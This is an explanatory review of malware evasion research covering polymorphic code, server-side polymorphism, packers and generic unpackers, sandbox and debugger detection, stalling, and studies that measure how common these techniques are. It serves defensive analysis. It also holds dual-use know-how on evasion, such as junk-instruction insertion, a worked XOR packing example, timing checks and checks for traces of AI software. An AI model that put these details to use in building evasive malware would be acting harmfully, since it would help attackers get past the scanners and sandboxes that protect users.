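Virus writers had less reason to accept these difficulties if simpler changes were enough to evade scanners. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, tested this by running original and altered versions of four known viruses (Chernobyl, z0mbie-6.b, f0sf0r0 and Hare) through three commercial scanners (Norton, McAfee and Command). All three scanners detected every original and missed every altered version. The alterations only inserted instructions that do nothing and shuffled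 the code, with jumps to preserve the order in which it ran. Norton missed Chernobyl even when only the do-nothing instructions were added.

The test covered only four viruses, and the scanners' developers could have fixed some of the misses easily. Christodorescu and Jha show one such fix, a Chernobyl signature that allows any number of do-nothing instructions between the real ones. But the viruses had been well known for years, and the scanners missed them after changes far simpler than Simile's.

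Christodorescu and Jha also built a prototype scanner, SAFE, which looks for a pattern of operations, whichever registers they use, and ignores irrelevant instructions and jumps. It detected ten versions of each virus and raised no false alarms on four clean programs. These results are less impressive because the researchers designed SAFE to withstand the kinds of changes they tested. SAFE was also slow, taking 16 minutes to check a clean program of about one megabyte for a single virus, not counting the time that two commercial tools needed to prepare the file.

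### Moving the engine to a server

A virus has to carry its engine because it makes its own copies. Malware that people download from a website doesn't have to copy itself, so its author can keep the engine on the server and give each visitor a different file, a technique called server-side polymorphism.

Running the engine on a server removes the restriction that Lakhotia and colleagues identified. The server keeps the original program and can start from it every time, so the engine never has to analyse one of its own disguised variants. The engine can also work from source code, which Ször and Ferrie note is much simpler to alter than machine code. The Apparition virus had already tried something similar on victims' computers. It carried its source code, changed the junk code in it, and recompiled itself if it found a compiler. On a server, the malware author can make sure a compiler is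 available, test each variant against scanners before release, or even have a language model do the rewriting.

Fiñones and Fernandez recommended letting a virus replicate in the laboratory for several generations to make sure that a detector catches every form. Server-side polymorphism deprives defenders of this test as well as a convenient signature, because the sample contains no engine to run or take apart. Researchers can download many variants and look for what they share, but the server's owner can refuse their requests or change the engine without warning.

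Defenders can block the server or get it shut down, a risk the attacker doesn't face with a virus that carries its engine. The attacker still gains overall, because a signature that fits only one variant may never match another victim's file. The gain is mostly in avoiding detection, because a thousand variants of a simple program are still simple to read, and an analyst who understands one may already know what the rest do.

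## What do packers hide, and have they grown more complex?

A packer, which stores a program compressed or encrypted until it runs, changes a file's appearance much as a polymorphic virus does. But a packer works on any finished program, so a malware author doesn't have to build a mutation engine. Like the virus, a packed program has to restore its code before doing anything else, and most unpacking tools exploit this.

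Some packers restore the original code in ways that are very hard to follow. Malware authors seldom used these packers between 2007 and 2014, and the typical packer changed little in those years. The evidence since then is less complete. On Windows, many malware authors have tried to make packing harder to notice, and on Android, commercial packers have become hard to undo.

### The date program in packed form

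Twelve bytes of the date program fetch the date, compare it with 1 March 2027, and branch. A very simple packer could combine each byte with the key 5a using exclusive or (XOR), which flips a bit wherever the key has a 1. Applying the same key again flips the bits back.

```
Original   e8 55 00 00 00   3d dd 4c 35 01   75 0c
Stored     b2 0f 5a 5a 5a   67 87 16 6f 5b   2f 56
```

When a disassembler reaches the stored bytes, it decodes them as instructions without reporting an error. It reads `b2 0f` as an instruction that puts 15 in a register, and each `5a` as one that takes a value off the stack, the program's scratch memory. These are real instructions, but the author never wrote them, and the call, the comparison and the date that the author did write are missing from the listing.

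The packed file also contains an unpacking routine, which works like the decryption routine of an encrypted virus. It restores the bytes in memory, then jumps to the original entry point, the address where the program would have started without the packer. The date program then runs as before.

Packers can hide a program's import table as well as its instructions. A Windows program normally has this table, which lists the system functions it calls and gives a reader a quick idea of what it can do. Cheng, Ming and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Paving the Way for Large-Scale Windows Malware Analysis*, found that packers typically erase the table and rebuild it at run time. Hupigon, a backdoor they tested, imports 575 functions, but after they packed it with a tool called FSG, the visible table listed only two. When they altered an open-source packer to leave the original table in place, 14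 more antivirus scanners recognized the malware.

Packing doesn't prove that a program is malicious. Developers first used packers to make files smaller, and some companies sell packers that protect legitimate software from copying.

### Watching for written code that runs

An analyst who recognizes the packer may have a tool that reverses it. A generic unpacker is meant to work even when the packer is unknown. It runs the sample, records the addresses the sample writes to, and waits until the sample executes one of them. In the packed date program, one such address is 401136, where the unpacking routine writes `e8` and the processor later executes the instruction. The unpacker then saves a copy of the memory, called a dump, for an analyst or a disassembler to read.

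PolyUnpack, a tool that Royal and colleagues presented in 2006, first disassembles the file to build a model of the code it contains. It then runs the program one instruction at a time and compares each instruction with the model. If an instruction isn't in the model, the program must have produced it during the run.

*Renovo* (Kang, Poosankam and Yin, 2007) runs the sample in an emulator and marks every memory location the sample writes to. When the sample executes code at a marked location, Renovo saves a dump and continues monitoring, because the new code may unpack more code.

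Both tools follow every instruction, which is slow. Martignoni, Christodorescu and Jha (2007) built *OmniUnpack* to be fast enough to run alongside an antivirus scanner. It tracks whole pages of memory, usually 4 kilobytes each, and uses the processor's memory protection to detect when a program executes a page it has changed. The scanner can then check the new code. OmniUnpack slowed packed benign programs by at most 11%.

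These tools can detect that new code is running, but not whether it is the original program or another unpacking routine. No procedure can decide this for every program, so unpackers use rules of thumb. *Eureka* (Sharif, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2008) describes a tool that saves a dump when the program exits or starts another process, which was enough for as much as 80% of the malware tested. The tool can also count pairs of bytes that are common in machine code, such as FF 15, which begins one kind of function call. If the counts rise, the program has probably replaced encrypted data with code. The counts agreed with a fuller check by disassembly for 1,248 of 1,291 malware files.

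The table below combines a comparison by Sharif and colleagues with speeds that Cheng and colleagues collected from the tools' own papers. The speeds are only a rough guide, because each tool's team used different packers and computers.

| Tool | What it watches | Layers of packing | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyUnpack | Each instruction | One | About 150 seconds per file |
| Renovo | Each instruction | Many | At least 8 times slower than a normal run |
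| OmniUnpack | Memory pages | Many | 5.3 seconds per file |
| Eureka | Requests to Windows | One or many | More than 90 files an hour |

All four tools depend on the sample unpacking itself while they monitor it. A sample that waits for a date or detects the tool may not unpack. Coogan, Debray and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Automatic Static Unpacking of Malware Binaries* (2009). They used static analysis to find the likely jump to the original code, worked backwards from it to extract the unpacking routine, and ran only that routine, inside their own tool.

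Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2015), in *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection*, point out that generic unpackers often rely on four assumptions about the packer:

- At some moment, all of the original code is in memory.
- If there are several layers of packing, the program unpacks them in order, and the original code is in the last one.
- The packer finishes before the original program starts, with one clear jump between them.
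- The unpacking routine and the original program run in the same process.

The packed date program satisfies all four. If a packer violates one, the tool may save the wrong code or only part of the right code.

### From one layer to one piece at a time

To find out how often real packers meet these assumptions, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues sorted packers into six types. Their system numbers code by layer. Code that comes straight from the file is layer 0, code that layer 0 writes and the program then executes is layer 1, and so on.

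| Type | How the original code appears |
|---|---|
| I | One routine restores all of it and jumps to it. |
| II | Several routines run in sequence, each unpacking the next, and the last restores the original code. |
| III | Execution moves back and forth between layers, and the original code may not be in the deepest one. There is still one clear jump to it. |
| IV | All of the original code is in memory at once, but other parts of the packer keep running in between parts of the program. |
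| V | The packer restores each piece only when the program needs it, and leaves it in memory. |
| VI | The packer restores each piece when the program needs it and packs it again afterwards. |

UPX, a popular free packer, is Type I. The types rank packers by how hard it is to recover the original program, so a packer can have many layers without ranking high. One sample protected with ACProtect had 216 layers, but the original code was in the second, and the rest belonged to the packer. The sample is Type IV because the packer regains control whenever the program calls certain system functions.

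Type V is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a packer restores the date program one short stretch at a time. On an ordinary day, it would restore the comparison and the code that prints "Not today.", but not the code that prints the other message. A dump taken at the end of the run would still show the comparison with 1 March 2027, so the analyst could set the clock to that date and run the program again to see the missing code.

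With Type VI, even the comparison would be gone by the end of the run, so the analyst would have to take several dumps along the way and join them. The commercial protector Armadillo has an option that works this way, using two processes. The first runs the program until it reaches a packed page of memory, and the second restores that page and lets the program continue. The whole program is never in memory at once, and the unpacking code runs in a different process, so at least two of the assumptions fail.

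Like Bueno and colleagues, the researchers leave out protectors that use a private virtual machine.

### Malware from 2007 to 2014

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues used the six types to classify two collections. The first held 685 samples made with 389 off-the-shelf packers, some in several versions or configurations. The second held 7,729 malicious files that users had submitted to Anubis, a public sandbox, between mid-2007 and mid-2014. The researchers took at most one file per malware family per month so that a few large families wouldn't dominate.

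They wanted the second collection to represent custom packers, which malware authors write for themselves, so they chose files that three packer-identification tools did not recognize but that contained a section with entropy above 7. Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Machine code usually scores between 5 and 7, while compressed or encrypted data comes close to 8.

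Each sample ran for up to 30 minutes in an emulator. Of the 7,729 files, 6,088 unpacked code.

| Type | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom packers |
|---|---|---|
| I | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| V | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Custom packers were less often trivial than off-the-shelf ones, but also less often extremely complex. Just under 1% of the files (57 of 6,088) used Type V or VI, so the assumption that all the original code is in memory at some moment held for almost every file. The other assumptions were less safe. In 826 files, about 14%, the original code was not in the last layer, so a tool that always saved the last layer would have saved the wrong code.

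The researchers saw no clear trend over time. Type III accounted for 63.8% of the custom packers in 2007 and 61.3% in 2014, while Type VI fell from 1.4% to zero. Type IV, however, rose from 11.3% to 15.0%, and most of that increase came by 2011. If each year contributed about 760 files, chance would seldom produce such a steady rise.

But the combined share of Types IV to VI grew only from 12.7% to 15.7% in seven years, and even that rise depends on an uncertain distinction. To tell Type III from Type IV, the system uses a rule of thumb to separate the packer's code from the original program. If it can't separate them, it counts the file as Type III. The researchers checked the rule by hand on some real examples, but they had no labelled collection on which to measure its accuracy.

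Malware authors who used well-known packers seem to have moved towards simpler ones. Among the recognized packers and installers in the Anubis database, UPX's share grew from 30% in 2007 to 55% in 2013. The share of Themida, a complex protector with a private virtual machine, fell from 6% to 0.6%. The tool used to identify packers may have had outdated signatures by 2013, so it could have missed newer packers.

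### Was moderate packing good enough?

More complex packers were available throughout these years. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest that malware authors ignored them because an average Type III packer gave enough protection against automated scanners. Types V and VI are harder to build and slow the program down, so a malware author would need a good reason to use them.

In *WaveAtlas*, Calvet, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues (2015) came to a similar view from different samples. They ran 100 samples from each of six malware families that had attracted a lot of attention from security researchers (Storm Worm, Waledac, Koobface, Conficker, Cutwail and Ramnit). About 98% were packed. Most followed a simple pattern in which the outer layers only protected the program and the last layer did the harm.

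In about a quarter of the samples, the harmful code was in the second-to-last layer. These samples belonged to Conficker and Ramnit, which insert short pieces of code into Windows library functions to intercept calls. The inserted code counted as a further layer, although it wasn't another layer of packing.

Calvet and colleagues were surprised that successful malware still used such simple packers. They attribute this to how little time and computing power antivirus products have to spend on each file on a user's machine. A packer that an analyst could undo in the laboratory may therefore still get past these products.

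Cheng and colleagues tested how well packers protect malware from antivirus scanners. On VirusTotal, 36 scanners correctly identified the unpacked Hupigon backdoor. The number fell to 30 when the researchers packed it with UPX, 21 with RLPack, 22 with MoleBox, and 8 with RLPack and MoleBox together. ACProtect, with its 216 layers, reduced it to 9. Stacking two modest packers therefore worked as well as using a far more elaborate one. This supports the idea that moderate packing was good enough, though the test used a single, well-known piece of malware.

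Sample selection could also explain some of the pattern. Each file in the custom collection had been flagged by at least three antivirus products, so malware whose packer evaded all of them would be missing. The results would also omit malware designed not to unpack in the emulator, which may account for some of the 1,641 files that never unpacked. Others may have merely contained compressed data.

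Calvet and colleagues also object that the Anubis collection depends on who happened to submit files and may not represent what ordinary users faced. Their own collection has a similar weakness, since it covers six famous families and only samples that ran normally in the laboratory. Together the studies are good evidence that the typical packer was only moderately complex, but they reveal much less about the hardest packers in use, which are the most likely to be missing from both collections.

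### Packed files that don't look packed

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues chose files with high entropy, which also excluded packed files with low entropy, such as the date program packed above. XORing its code with the byte 5a replaces every 00 with 5a, every 01 with 5b, and so on. Each new value is as common as the one it replaced, so the code's entropy stays the same.

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020) measured how common packing is among low-entropy malware in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*. They collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs from 2013 to 2019 with an entropy below 7, both overall and in every section. They ran each program for up to 40 minutes and discarded those that did too little to judge. They found that 14,583 of the remaining 46,295 (31.5%) were packed with a low-entropy method. Another 11.6% contained high-entropy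 code in gaps outside the file's sections, which the usual checks don't cover.

Most of the low-entropy methods were very simple. About 30% of these packed files used XOR with a single byte, as in the date program, and another 47% used XOR with a longer key. Some malware writers added repetitive filler to lower the entropy. A program used by GreyEnergy, a group that spied on energy companies, merely stored its bytes in a different order. The malware writers had put their effort into making these files look unpacked, so once an analyst knows that one is packed, recovering the code may be easy.

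A laboratory that uses entropy to decide which files to unpack will skip packed files with low entropy and may mistake the unpacking routine for the whole program. To improve detection, Mantovani and colleagues trained classifiers on features that earlier researchers had proposed, such as file structure and byte patterns. The classifiers still missed between 12% and 33% of the packed files, and those that missed the fewest wrongly flagged 6–7% of the unpacked ones. Running every file would find more of the packed ones but take much longer.

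This also makes it hard to say how much malware is packed. *Precise system-wide concatic malware unpacking* (2019) cites a 2008 estimate of more than 80%, whereas Dambra and colleagues found off-the-shelf packers or similar protections in about 22% of their Windows samples. On macOS, *MALET & Katalina* (2026) reports signs of packing in only 610 malware samples, or 1.36% of the collection. It names only one packer, UPX, and reports no sign of Themida or comparable protectors. These figures come from static analysis, which could have missed custom packers, but a gap this large suggests that packing is much less common on macOS.

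### Faster unpacking on Windows, harder unpacking on Android

None of these later studies sorts malware into the six types, so the data series for custom packers ends in 2014. Researchers have also tested whether unpacking tools still work, which gives more direct evidence of the effort needed per sample.

On Windows, Cheng and colleagues' tool, BinUnpack, avoids following the layers by waiting until the program calls a system function through a rebuilt import table, which probably means the original code has started. In tests on 38 packed versions of Hupigon, including combinations of packers and two versions protected with Themida, it recovered the code every time, in 0.2 seconds on average. ACProtect's 216 layers took 0.29 seconds. Three earlier tools often crashed or ran out of time, and when they worked, they usually needed several seconds to several minutes.

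Extra layers hardly matter to a tool like this, but it depends on the packer rebuilding the import table in a recognizable way, and packers can interfere with that. *Obfuscation-Resilient Executable Payload Extraction From Packed Malware* (Cheng et al., 2021) describes advanced packers that disguise the program's calls to system functions. An analyst who has recovered the code may still be unable to see which functions it calls, which makes it hard to read.

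The situation on Android is less favourable for analysts. Developers can upload a finished app to a commercial packing service and get back a protected version without understanding how the protection works. Asghari and Zhao (2025), in *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, examined 12,341 apps and found that 38% were packed. The share was 58.8% among apps from a Chinese store and 2% among the others. These were ordinary apps, so the figures don't measure how much Android malware is packed.

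Asghari and Zhao then tried the unpackers they could obtain. Youpk's developers claim that it handles the Chinese packer Ijiami, but it recovered no code from 86% of 120 apps packed with Ijiami. The code it did recover was incomplete or depended on parts of the app that it had not captured. On 20 other packed apps, DexHunter failed completely and BlackDex often crashed. The packers detected and stopped two more tools. Some commercial packers also release code only when the app needs it, as Type V packers do on Windows, so there may be no moment when a tool could save all the code.

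Asghari and Zhao conclude that none of the existing unpackers remains effective. Their tests support this for the tools they ran, but they could not test several newer unpackers, including two from 2025, because these were unavailable. DexHunter, which they did test, dates from 2015 and was built for a version of Android from that time. Some of the failures may therefore be due to poor maintenance, though analysts still can't rely on the tools that failed.

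Commercial services also weaken one of the reasons Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues gave for why complex packers are rare. A malware author who uses such a service doesn't have to develop the packer, and the company keeps it up to date. But Chinese services often require a mainland phone number and proof of the customer's real name, which most malware authors would rather not provide.

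## How does malware tell that it is being watched, and what have analysts done about it?

Generic unpackers and sandboxes depend on a sample behaving in the laboratory as it would on a victim's computer. An evasive sample checks for signs of an analysis environment, and if it finds any, it quits, waits or does something harmless. The 200 Phorpiex samples that quit within seconds in Andam and colleagues' sandbox may have been evasive, since McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* lists Phorpiex among the families that inspect a computer's hardware.

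Analysts can counter every common kind of check, but each countermeasure slows the analysis, reduces its detail or requires extra machines. Most evasive samples use only one or two well-known techniques, so the less demanding countermeasures are often enough. Automated sandboxes, which have only a few minutes per sample, do not always use even those.

### Signs that a program is under analysis

A debugger lets an analyst pause a program, look at its memory and run it one instruction at a time. Using a debugger always changes something. For example, Windows records that a debugger is attached to a program, and the program can look up that record.

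Most sandboxes run samples in virtual machines. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and lets them use the real processor for most of their work. Other sandboxes use emulators, and both approaches leave traces. A virtual machine may contain devices named after the hypervisor's maker, and an emulator may get the result of a rare instruction slightly wrong.

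Some tools use instrumentation, which inserts monitoring code into a program while it runs. The inserted code takes up space, so the tool has to run an altered copy of the program from another part of memory. The program may notice this if it finds that its instructions are not at the address it expects (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021, *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*).

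All of these tools also slow the program down, which malware can detect by timing its own operations. If an operation that normally takes 100 ticks of the processor's clock takes 2,000, something has probably intervened. The program may not be able to identify whether the cause is a debugger, a hypervisor or instrumentation, but it can quit anyway.

Afianian and colleagues distinguish between evading a person with a debugger and evading an automated sandbox. A check for analysis usually hinders the person less. In machine code it often ends in a comparison and a branch, like the date check in the example program, and an analyst who finds the branch can force the program down the other path. Most sandbox runs are unattended, so a sandbox that doesn't defeat the check in advance will miss the behaviour behind it.

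### Moving the observer out of reach

Analysts can leave fewer traces by keeping the analysis tool out of the machine that runs the sample. *Ether* (Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues, 2008) does this by monitoring the sample from the hypervisor, using features that Intel had added to its processors to support virtual machines. It installs nothing in the virtual machine itself, so the sample has no monitoring program to find.

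Working from outside makes the analysis harder, because a tool reads the raw contents of the memory and the processor and has to work out which bytes represent a file or a running program. In *V2E* (2012), Yan, Jayachandra and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. Platforms like Ether are hard to detect but slow and poor at detailed monitoring, while emulators monitor in detail well but are easier to detect. Their system combines the two.

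Ether still needs a hypervisor, which leaves its own traces. In 2011, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel therefore built BareBox, which runs samples on an ordinary physical computer, known as bare metal. Checks for virtual machines find nothing there because no virtual machine is running. But a physical computer runs one sample at a time, and the laboratory has to restore it after each infection. Maffia and colleagues note that bare-metal analysis handles fewer samples and complicates monitoring.

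A laboratory can reserve its few physical machines for the samples that need them if it can identify those samples. To do this, it can run each sample in several environments and compare the results, as Kirat and colleagues did with a later system, BareCloud. A sample that sends data to a server from a physical computer but quits in a virtual machine is probably evasive. The method works even if no one knows which check the sample uses, and researchers have discovered new checks this way.

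However, every sample now needs at least two runs, and some differences have nothing to do with evasion. The date program would print different messages on machines set to different dates, and a server may respond during one run but not the next. Also, a sample that detects every environment in the comparison will behave the same way in all of them and look harmless.

### Giving the sample false answers

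It is often easier to leave the traces in place and give the malware false information about them. Maffia and colleagues built a tool called Pepper, which uses instrumentation to recognize 53 evasive techniques. It interferes with only 17, because the others could not have revealed Pepper or the virtual machine it ran in. When a sample checks with the processor whether a hypervisor is present, Pepper changes the result to "no". When a sample looks up the number of processors, Pepper reports four, although the virtual machine has one.

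Pepper also controls the time reported to a sample. If a sample calls a Windows function to pause for ten minutes, Pepper could shorten the pause to one second and add the missing 599 seconds to a virtual clock. Whenever the sample later reads the time, Pepper returns the real time plus 599 seconds, so ten minutes appear to have passed.

A sandbox's false answers to malware have to be consistent with one another. The Locky ransomware checked whether one operation took at least ten times as long as another, as it should on a real computer. Making both look equally fast would have revealed the sandbox. Pepper alternates between halving a measured interval and cutting it to a twentieth. If both operations took 1,000 ticks, Locky would measure 500 and 50, which gives the required ratio of ten.

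Maffia and colleagues tested Pepper on 37 samples known to be evasive. It recognized and countered every technique they had confirmed through manual reverse engineering. They also protected a small harmless program with a demo version of Themida, with all of Themida's evasive options switched on, and it ran normally under Pepper.

This worked because all the techniques were already known. A tool like Pepper can't counter a new technique until someone discovers it and writes a false answer for it. The monitoring also slows samples down. In a test on 1,000 samples, Pepper added 115% to the running time on average, so a five-minute run covered about as much as an ordinary run of two minutes and twenty seconds.

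*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) tries to reduce human work by having a language model write the rules that get a sample past its checks. The tool succeeded with the malware families Injectorx and Jalapeno, where every existing sandbox in the comparison failed, but existing sandboxes did far better on SmokeLoader.

### Why no disguise is perfect

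Dinaburg and colleagues call an analysis tool transparent if it has no side effects that malware can detect unconditionally. "Unconditionally" matters because a sample can often detect the tool with outside help. Monitoring takes time, and a sandbox can hide the delay only by falsifying the clocks it controls. A sample with an internet connection can get the time from another computer. The sandbox could falsify that reply too. It could also cut the connection, but many samples do little when they can't reach their server.

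To match a real processor, an emulator must reproduce every instruction exactly, including results that processor manuals leave undefined, and no general procedure can decide whether it does. But a sandbox only has to pass the fixed set of checks in the sample it is running.

Bare-metal analysis runs a sample on a physical computer, so there is no virtual hardware to hide. The sample can still stay inactive until the analysis is over, or detect that the computer shows few signs of use. McAfee's prediction that bare-metal analysis will "certainly defeat any form of evasive behavior" therefore goes too far.

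### Waiting out the sandbox

To use stalling, a malware author needs to know only that the sandbox will stop before long. According to McAfee, malware first stalled by requesting a delay from Windows. Sandboxes began to skip such delays, so malware authors added checks that the expected time had passed. Some samples then made huge numbers of pointless requests to Windows, and others ran long loops of their own code, much as the Bistro virus had done against antivirus emulators in 2000. A loop is harder to skip than a requested delay because the sandbox first has to detect that the work is useless. McAfee reports that advanced sandboxes can now do this, but its account leads up to a description of its own product and gives no test results.

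To test how sandboxes behave in practice, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count*, submitted a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds. Over the next month, 32 sandboxes ran it. No run lasted more than about four minutes, and some lasted only 30 seconds. Only four sandboxes shortened the program's delays, although skipping a simple delay is one of the oldest and easiest countermeasures.

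The short runs are understandable, because about 400,000 new malicious programs appear in a day. Running each one for two minutes would keep about 560 machines busy around the clock, and running each for 15 minutes would take about 4,200.

Küchler and colleagues ran 86,019 malicious and 14,014 benign samples for up to 15 minutes each to find out what a short run misses. They collected the samples from VirusTotal between November 2019 and May 2020 and ran each one on the day it first appeared, when the servers the malware relied on were likely to be working. An emulator recorded each run and replayed it later for detailed monitoring, which took about an hour per sample.

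About 98% of the basic blocks that ran during the 15 minutes had already run within the first two. A basic block is a stretch of instructions that always runs from beginning to end without branching. Samples still active at the end showed the same pattern. They kept making requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but mostly from code that had already run, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another.

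This is good news for sandbox operators, but the 98% refers only to code that ran, and a single run typically executed between 10% and 40% of a sample's code. If a sample has 1,000 basic blocks and a 15-minute run reaches 220 of them, a two-minute run will reach about 216. The 780 blocks that neither run reaches might run only on another date, after a command from a server, or on a computer that the malware doesn't recognize as a sandbox.

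Stalling also limits the finding. Suppose the date program ran a useless loop for 20 minutes before comparing the dates. The loop's few blocks would all run within the first second, and no new ones would run in the rest of the 15 minutes. By this measurement, two minutes would seem enough to see everything, even though the program had not yet reached its only interesting instruction.

Küchler and colleagues measured the simplest kind of stalling, in which a sample calls one of two Windows sleep functions. About 14% of the malicious samples did so, and three quarters of these slept for less than a minute in total. Only 3.1% of all malicious samples slept for more than three minutes, and 2.3% for more than ten. Analysts can't simply wait out those few, however, because the total sleep time requested across all the malicious samples was more than 1,000 years.

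The researchers conclude that a sandbox that doesn't skip sleep calls will completely miss 2–3% of samples. Stalling must cause more misses than that, because the figure leaves out loops and other ways of waiting. About 11% of the samples that ran for the full 15 minutes repeatedly waited for some event. Some of these were stalling and others had a real reason to wait, but the researchers could not say how many were in each group.

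They also discarded 8,402 malicious samples, about 10%, that did too little to count as having run properly. Some were broken or lacked a file they needed, and others may have detected the emulator. The 98% therefore covers only samples that ran properly. A sample that quits early without doing harm may not be evasive. Blackmoon, which attacks online banking, looks for particular programs to tamper with and stops if it finds none, as happened in this sandbox.

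Newer work supports the case for short runs. *The rhythm of execution* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the chance of learning anything new from a sample is 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. AlphaGalileo's *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* reports that the study covered more than 110,000 samples and found over 90% of the useful information in the first three minutes. The chance of learning more falls slowly after that, so no stopping time catches everything. Longer runs are worthwhile for some purposes, such as finding network addresses. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which hour-long runs revealed more than four times as many addresses as the first five minutes did.

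A laboratory can also vary the time it gives each sample. *MAXS* points out that most of the samples that sandboxes run are repackaged versions of malware they have already analysed, and proposes stopping a run early once it seems unlikely to reveal anything new. The time saved could go to samples that stall, or to runs on bare-metal machines.

### Computers that look unused

A freshly restored sandbox has no browsing history, few documents and nobody moving the mouse. Malware can look for these signs of use instead of signs of analysis, and a physical computer in a laboratory lacks them too. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that used such signs of use to tell real computers from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy.

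Defenders responded by filling their sandboxes with documents and simulating a user. In *SoK: An Essential Guide For Using Malware Sandboxes*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues tested how much a careful setup helps, using 1,471 samples from eight families. Following their guidelines increased the activity they could observe by a factor of 1.6 to 11.3. The guidelines cover how to monitor the samples as well as adding signs of use, so the increase can't be attributed to signs of use alone. Some samples still failed to run or evaded analysis, and the researchers conclude that no single sandbox setup works for everything.

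To pass for a real computer, a sandbox also needs the kinds of software that people now install. Sui and colleagues looked for traces of AI software, such as coding assistants and programs that run language models locally, in seven sandboxes and on three real computers that had such software. Twelve kinds of trace appeared on the real computers and in none of the sandboxes. Traditional checks for virtual machines could not reliably distinguish the sandboxes from the real computers, which suggests that defenders have largely learned to defeat those checks.

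The new traces are hard to imitate convincingly. An empty folder with the right name is easy to create, but a sample can check whether the folder contains what it should. To pass closer inspection, the sandbox needs real software that somebody keeps up to date. Sui and colleagues found that building a convincing imitation takes far more effort than detecting a poor one.

However, they tested sandboxes and did not measure how much malware uses such checks. They also chose the three real computers because those machines had AI software. Malware that ran only where it found such software would avoid these sandboxes, but it would also not run on the computers of victims who don't have it.

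### How much malware is evasive?

Earlier estimates of how common anti-analysis techniques are in malware varied widely. Maffia and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 0.03% of samples contained techniques aimed at the Anubis sandbox, and a 2012 study in which 81.4% contained techniques against virtual machines. The studies counted different things, and the second covered only 883 samples.

Maffia and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows files under Pepper. These included 20,000 malicious samples from each year between 2016 and 2020, a recent collection of 697 families, malware from targeted attacks, and legitimate programs. The table covers the files that started and shows how many of them used at least one evasive technique.

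| Files | Evasive |
|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2017 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2019 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 40.4% |
| Malware from targeted attacks | 29.6% |
| Legitimate programs | 8.4% |

The share rose from about 30% to just over 40%, but all the increase came in the last two years. Before counting, the researchers excluded four techniques that programs mostly use for innocent reasons. For example, a program may look up the mouse position to open a menu there. In about 92% of cases, samples that used one of the four behaved the same way whatever answer they received. For three common debugger checks, that happened in only 4% of cases.

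"Evasive" also covers more here than checking for an analysis environment. It includes techniques that damage information in memory to stop an analyst from saving a usable dump. One of these, which packers often use, was the most common technique of all. The figures could therefore overstate how many samples detect analysis, but they could also understate it, because Pepper can't count undocumented techniques.

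*A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) covered a longer period with fewer samples. The researchers looked for 92 techniques in 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and found that the prevalence of evasive malware had increased by 12%, which they call slight. The particular techniques used changed much more. Neither this study nor that of Maffia and colleagues shows evasion becoming dominant. Their results fit together reasonably well, since the sharpest increases that Maffia and colleagues found came in 2019 and 2020, at or after the end of the period that Galloro and colleagues studied.

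Galloro and colleagues also examined how the security community reacts to new techniques. A published countermeasure doesn't help until sandboxes adopt it. In Küchler and colleagues' test, 28 sandboxes ran every delay in full, which shows that adoption can take a long time even when the trick is old.

Half of the evasive samples used only one technique, and the average in each year was about two, although one sample used 34. Samples protected with off-the-shelf tools such as Themida used about four. The researchers found at least one evasive sample in 472 of the families, but every sample was evasive in only 33. An analyst who can't get one sample to run may find another from the same family that runs without trouble.

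### Is targeted malware more evasive?

Maffia and colleagues studied 3,769 samples that security companies and researchers had linked to targeted attacks, and found that 29.6% were evasive. That share was no higher than among ordinary malware in any year, although spies and other well-funded attackers might be expected to take more care than ordinary criminals. The evasive samples used an average of 1.7 techniques.

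The targeted samples used different techniques from ordinary malware. They interfered with memory dumps less often and used time-based techniques more often. They also spread their checks more evenly over the run, and 17% of them were still using evasive techniques in its last tenth, compared with 11% of ordinary malware. Those that didn't begin by looking for a debugger most often began by examining the computer's resources. Maffia and colleagues suggest that these samples were checking whether they had reached the right victim.

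Counting known techniques is a poor way to measure evasion by malware that runs only on one company's computers. Such malware doesn't need to check for sandboxes, because it won't run in one anyway. Some malware encrypts its harmful code with a key taken from the victim's machine. The collection also contains only attacks that somebody discovered and reported. The results show that known targeted malware doesn't use more of the standard tricks than ordinary malware, but they can't show that it is as easy to analyse.

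### Checks that turn away victims

The most striking change in malware's checks between 2016 and 2020 was a shift from virtual machines toward debuggers. A check for one brand of virtual machine was the most common technique in 2016 and 2017, but it fell to eighth place in 2018 and was out of the top 20 by 2020. Checks for debuggers became more common throughout the period. Maffia and colleagues put recent use at about 20% for virtual-machine checks and 80% for anti-debugging. These must be percentages of evasive samples, since only about 40% of all samples were evasive.

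The researchers suggest that malware authors gave up on virtual-machine checks because companies now run many of their servers in virtual machines. A sample that doesn't run in a virtual machine avoids some sandboxes but also loses valuable victims. Avoiding debuggers is safer, since few victims have one attached to a program they have just opened. The researchers think that anti-debugging grew because more security professionals can now reverse engineer malware.

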